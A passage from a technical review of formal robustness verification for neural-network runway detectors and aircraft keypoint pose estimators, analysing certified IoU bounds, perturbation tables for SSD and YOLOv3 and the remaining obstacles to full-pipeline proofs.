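| Every edge 1 pixel outwards | 220 | 160 | 0.73 |
| Naive combination, not a real box | 220 | 108 | 0.40 |

The lowest of the 16 IoU values is 0.68, so the exact method certifies the box at an IoU threshold of 0.5, while the naive method does not. The exact method adds little computing time because the IoU step takes negligible time compared with bounding the coordinates.

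Small runways remain difficult even with the exact method. The 20×8 box keeps an IoU of at least 0.5 as long as every coordinate stays within 1.6 pixels, but for a box 2 pixels wide and 4 high, the limit is only 0.38 pixels. Rossetti (2026) notes in *VerifIoU*, a commentary on the method, that the lower bound drops to zero if the intervals are wide enough for the left edge to cross the right one. For the 2-pixel-wide box, this happens at an uncertainty of 1 pixel.

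### How much noise the runway network provably tolerates

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on LARD images of approaches to one airport, from 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles (about 610 to 2,000 m) away. They reduced the images to 256×256 pixels and counted a box as certified if its IoU could not fall below 0.5. With independent changes to every pixel, which they call white noise, the certified shares were:

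| Coordinate bounds | IoU bounds | ε = 0.0004 | ε = 0.0006 | ε = 0.0008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | naive | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CROWN-IBP | exact | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |
| CROWN | naive | 25.0% | 2.8% | 0% |
| CROWN | exact | 97.2% | 75.0% | 27.8% |

The team selected 40 images, but the percentages fit a total of 36. The last row corresponds to 35, 27 and 10 boxes, and 97.2% is not possible with 40 images. The network's box probably already missed the IoU threshold on four clean images, which would leave nothing to certify. If those four count as failures, the last row becomes 87.5%, 67.5% and 25%.

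The ε values are probably on the 0–1 scale, where they equal 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 levels out of 255. On the 0–255 scale they would be even smaller. An 8-bit image cannot store changes of less than one level, so the certificates give no guarantee against an attacker who alters an 8-bit image at the network's input size.

The proved limits can cover some changes an attacker makes to the full frame before it is resized. Reducing a cropped 2448×2048 LARD frame to 256×256 merges about 76 pixels into one. If the software averages them and does not round the result, raising 7 of the 76 by one level changes the average by about 0.09 levels. A certificate at ε = 0.0004 covers that change, but not a one-level change to every pixel.

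The PGD attack by Lébé and colleagues nearly disabled their SSD detector with a perturbation that, if spread evenly over the image, would change each value by 0.00056 on the 0–1 scale. This is between the two smallest values in the table, and Cohen and colleagues certified most of their boxes at both.

The results are compatible because the attack could concentrate its changes on the runway, had 16 times as many values to change, and targeted a much larger network. But the comparison shows that the small network's certificates provide little information about a detector someone might install.

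### Why an uncertified box is not a successful attack

At ε = 0.0008, 26 of the 36 boxes had no certificate, meaning the verifier could not rule out an attack that pushes their IoU below 0.5. The cause could be a fragile network or loose bounds, so the result does not show that such attacks exist.

The number of certified boxes in the table depends heavily on the bounding method. At ε = 0.0004, CROWN-IBP with exact IoU bounds certified 3 boxes, while CROWN certified 35. The network and images were the same, so CROWN-IBP failed to certify at least 32 boxes that no attack at that ε could break. Some boxes that CROWN could not certify at ε = 0.0008 may also be unbreakable at that ε.

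Running PGD on the 26 undecided boxes would be easy and might settle some of them. Each successful attack would prove that the network is fragile on that image, but the remaining boxes would stay undecided. The certified share is therefore a lower bound on the share of images that withstand every attack, and the share that survives an actual attack is an upper bound.

### Brightness, contrast and distance

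The network provably tolerated larger changes when they affected every pixel in the same way. Cohen and colleagues also tested brightness, which adds the same amount to every pixel, and contrast, which multiplies every pixel by the same factor. These are the results with CROWN and the exact IoU bounds:

| Change | Size (0–1 scale for brightness) | Certified boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.004, or 1.0 level | 94.4% |
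| Brightness | 0.006, or 1.5 levels | 86.1% |
| Brightness | 0.008, or 2.0 levels | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01, presumably ±1% | 82.5% |
| Contrast | 0.02, presumably ±2% | 58.8% |
| Contrast | 0.03, presumably ±3% | 38.1% |

The network had more than twice as many certified boxes under a brightness change of 0.008 as under the largest noise level in the previous table, which is a tenth that size. An attacker who can change only brightness chooses one number instead of 196,608, and most of the pixels' effects on the box may cancel when they all change together. But a change of 0.008 is only two brightness levels, and a passing cloud can change the brightness of a camera image much more.

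The brightness and noise percentages are consistent with a sample of 36 images, but the contrast percentages are consistent with 97. The contrast test therefore probably used a different sample, so it is risky to compare the brightness and contrast results closely.

The team also analyzed frames from one landing approach under a brightness change of 0.002, about half a level. The change had little effect on most of the selected frames, but the bounds became much worse when the aircraft was too far away, and in one frame the lowest possible IoU was 0.34. Cohen and colleagues call this an instability and a design flaw, and suggest either adding a separate safety mechanism or training the network with certified bounds.

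That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because 0.34 is a lower bound and the real IoU may never fall that far. Distant boxes are also harder to certify because they are smaller. It would still be sensible to treat the distant part of the approach as unproven, and Cohen and colleagues ask at what distance engineers should expect a detector to be stable.

### Proofs for SSD and YOLOv3 on runway images

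In *IoUCert*, Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026) made the largest advance since 2024 by certifying recognisable detector designs instead of a network that only outputs four numbers. They trained an SSD with 11.3 million weights and two versions of YOLOv3-tiny with 8.7 million each, all on LARD.

These detectors do not predict corners directly. They start from anchors, which are boxes of preset sizes and positions, and predict how to shift and stretch them. In SSD, the width is

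w = p · exp(v·o),

where p is the anchor's width, o is the network's output and v is a fixed constant. The detector then places the left and right edges half a width either side of the predicted centre. If a verifier converts this to separate intervals for each edge, it forgets that both edges depend on the same width.

For the 20×8 runway, suppose the predicted box's centre is known to stay within half a pixel of the true centre in both directions, and its width and height within 1 pixel of their true values. Each edge can then move by up to 1 pixel, as before, and the method of Cohen and colleagues again gives a lowest IoU of 0.68. But that result comes from a box 18 pixels wide, and the width cannot fall below 19. Using the limits on centre and size directly raises the lowest IoU to 0.83.

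Brückner and colleagues prove that the extreme IoU values must lie among 169 candidate boxes, whatever the size of the network. They also correct typos in Cohen and colleagues' published derivatives. On the SSD, their IoU intervals were more than 50% narrower than those from the older method, but the total time was about the same because tighter bounds take longer to compute. With a brightness change of 0.05, an image took an average of 405 seconds with the new bounds and 390 with the old ones.

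YOLOv3 also needed better bounds for its LeakyReLU activations, which shrink negative values instead of setting them to zero. The lower bound is a line that can have any slope from the negative-side slope to 1. Earlier work always used the negative-side slope, but Brückner and colleagues use whichever of these two extremes leaves less area between the upper and lower bounds. For inputs between −2 and 5 and a negative-side slope of 0.1, this reduces the area from 15.75 to 6.3.

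A detector also produces many candidate boxes, and the verifier has to consider every one that could have the highest confidence. If one candidate's confidence lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and another's between 0.7 and 0.8, either could rank highest, so both must have a high enough IoU. When the bounds are too loose to decide, the verifier splits the problem into smaller ones and tries again, for up to 30 minutes per image.

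The table gives the number of certified images out of 50 for each network. The team selected only images in which the network had detected the runway correctly.

| Network and input size | Change | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, 128×128 | Brightness | 40 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| SSD, 128×128 | Contrast | 42 | 30 | 14 | 0 |
| YOLOv3-tiny, 64×64 | Brightness | 50 | 50 | 47 | 28 |
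| YOLOv3-tiny, 64×64 | Contrast | 50 | 50 | 49 | 0 |
| YOLOv3-tiny, 128×128 | Brightness | 50 | 42 | 40 | 12 |
| YOLOv3-tiny, 128×128 | Contrast | 50 | 43 | 40 | 0 |

Nearly all the uncertified images here are proven failures, unlike those of Cohen and colleagues. The verifier timed out on only three, all for the SSD at a brightness change of 0.5. In one example, the IoU of a YOLOv3 network's box fell from 0.89 on the original runway image to 0.11 on the altered one, although the runway was still easy to see.

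A contrast change of ε = 1.0 presumably lets the contrast factor reach zero, which produces a blank image, and every network fails. A brightness change of ε = 1.0 on the 0–1 scale would turn the whole frame white if the verifier limited pixels to valid values, yet 28 runways still passed. The verifier probably allows values above 1, which no camera produces, or uses another scale for brightness. The brightness results are therefore hard to translate into real lighting.

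The 128×128 YOLOv3 was more accurate than the 64×64 version, with an mAP@50 of 98.8% compared with 86.6%, but it was less robust, with fewer certified images at most of the larger brightness and contrast changes. Both networks resisted motion blur well. With a full-strength blur five pixels long, the 128×128 network kept 44 to 49 of its 50 certificates, depending on the blur's direction.

Small changes to a network can make proofs much easier. Brückner and colleagues replaced max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small area, with average pooling, which CROWN can represent exactly. The replacement lowered mAP@50 by only 0.3 points on 64×64 images. At a brightness change of 0.3, the verifier certified all 50 images in an average of 56 seconds. With max pooling, it certified 15, found failures in two and timed out on the other 33.

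None of these runway tests let the pixels change independently. They show how the detectors respond to changes in light, contrast or blur, but do not rule out a successful PGD attack at any ε.

### Proofs for corners and position

Certifying the box covers only the first step of pose estimation, because the PnP solver takes corners as input. In *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023) verified U-Nets that find the keypoints used to estimate a landing aircraft's position. Like Cohen and colleagues, they tested noise, brightness and contrast.

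Cohen and colleagues combined the two sets of results by taking the smaller limit at each stage. These are the largest changes at which every tested image had a certificate:

| Change | Runway box | Keypoints | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.0002 | 0.00000001 | 0.00000001 |
| Brightness | 0.002 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Contrast | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

On the 0–1 scale, the combined noise limit is about 1/400,000 of a level, far too small to matter in practice. The verifier certified no keypoints at a noise level of 0.001. This may be due as much to the verifier as to the network, since a U-Net is harder to bound than a small box network.

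Cohen and colleagues describe their combination as naive, and it does not certify the whole chain. The keypoint certificate applies to a particular crop of the runway, but a perturbation that moves the box also changes the crop. A box with an IoU of 0.5 passes the first stage even if it cuts off half the runway, and the keypoint network then receives an image that its certificate does not cover. A proof for the whole chain would have to cover every crop the first stage could produce.

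The combination is also unreliable where only some images have certificates. At a brightness change of 0.006, the combined table gives 80% because each stage certifies at least 80% of the images. If the two stages fail on different images, only 60% might pass both.

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, included the PnP solver in their certification. They object that Kouvaros and colleagues covered only very slight perturbations and left the solver out. Their example is an overhead view of an aircraft parked at an airport, with 23 keypoints, so it does not provide evidence about runway detectors.

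The method starts from the position error that the system can accept. A sensitivity analysis of the solver converts this into a maximum error for each keypoint. The network produces a heatmap for each keypoint, and the brightest pixel gives the keypoint's location. The verifier checks that this pixel always lies within the maximum error. It treats every pixel as a class, so existing tools for classifiers can handle the problem.

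Luo and colleagues also certify against blends of images instead of changes bounded by a per-pixel ε. The user supplies an original image and several altered versions, such as a darker one and a blurred one, and the certificate covers every weighted average of them. These averages can include large, realistic changes that an ε limit would exclude. But with two altered images, an attacker can vary only two weights independently, so the set leaves out almost all pixel attacks.

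Giving each keypoint its own limit is stricter than necessary, because the error in a position estimate depends on how the keypoint errors combine. Suppose the near edge of a runway is 20 pixels wide, and the range estimate is acceptable if that width is wrong by at most 1 pixel. Separate limits would allow each near corner to move only half a pixel sideways, because the corners might move in opposite directions. But if both corners move 2 pixels to the right, the width does not change and the range estimate is still correct.

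Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, verify all the keypoints together. They write the acceptable combinations of errors as a set of linear inequalities, then search for heatmaps that violate at least one of them. The search is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the program has no solution, the network is certified. They report that this method still works under strict error limits where checking each keypoint separately fails.

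If the search finds a solution, the result is usually undecided, because the set of heatmaps is larger than the set that real images can produce, and the solution may be a heatmap that the network would never return. The abstract nevertheless describes such solutions as counterexamples. Luo and Liu illustrate their method with a parked aircraft. Runways would be a natural next test, since small corner errors that are consistent with one another can produce a wrong position.

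### What still prevents a proof for a full detector

Non-maximum suppression is one obstacle to proving these limits. In images with a single runway, Brückner and colleagues can avoid it by following only the most confident box. An image with parallel runways needs several correct boxes, and the verifier would have to cover every way in which one candidate box might suppress another. They leave this for future work.

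Newer architectures are also hard to verify. Brückner and colleagues single out attention layers and anchor-free heads as problems, and the YOLOv8 and YOLOv11 networks trained on LARD 2.0 are anchor-free. Other attempts have produced loose bounds even on simple networks. *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection* (Elboher, Raviv and colleagues, 2024) extended formal verification from classifiers to detectors by adding IoU to the network as an extra layer, but according to Brückner and colleagues this gives loose bounds for the minimum, maximum and division steps. *Towards Certified Object Detectors* (Nirala and Sarkar, 2025) verifies runway detection with YOLO, but Brückner and colleagues list it among the methods tested only on toy models.

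In *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) include non-maximum suppression and address the case in which a small perturbation makes an object disappear. They estimate the range of the network's outputs for perturbations drawn from a chosen distribution, then formally verify the suppression step within that range. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic, and Brückner and colleagues say that the method's certificates are unsound even for small models. Even a sound guarantee for nearly all random perturbations would be weak protection against an attacker, who does not choose perturbations at random.

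LipSSD limits the network's sensitivity by design, which could make it easier to prove limits on the confidence scores. LipSSD's box coordinates are unconstrained, so they would still need a separate proof.

Camera roll needs a different kind of proof because the true box changes as the image rotates. Rossetti points out that the method of Cohen and colleagues assumes a fixed true box, which suits noise and brightness but not rotation. If a runway 7 pixels wide and 16 high rolls by 15° about its centre, the smallest upright box around it measures about 11 by 17 pixels. A detector that returned exactly this new box would have an IoU of only 0.59 with the old one.

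Image size may be the hardest problem to avoid. The largest runway images that Brückner and colleagues verified were 128×128 pixels, and LARD 2.0 images have 64 times as many pixels. For the 64×64 network, they also had to crop the images so that the runway was at least 10 pixels in size, which makes the most distant runways easier to see. With a brightness change of 0.5, verifying the larger YOLOv3 took an average of 593 seconds per image on a powerful desktop computer. At that rate, verifying it on LARD's 2,221 synthetic test images would take about 15 days.
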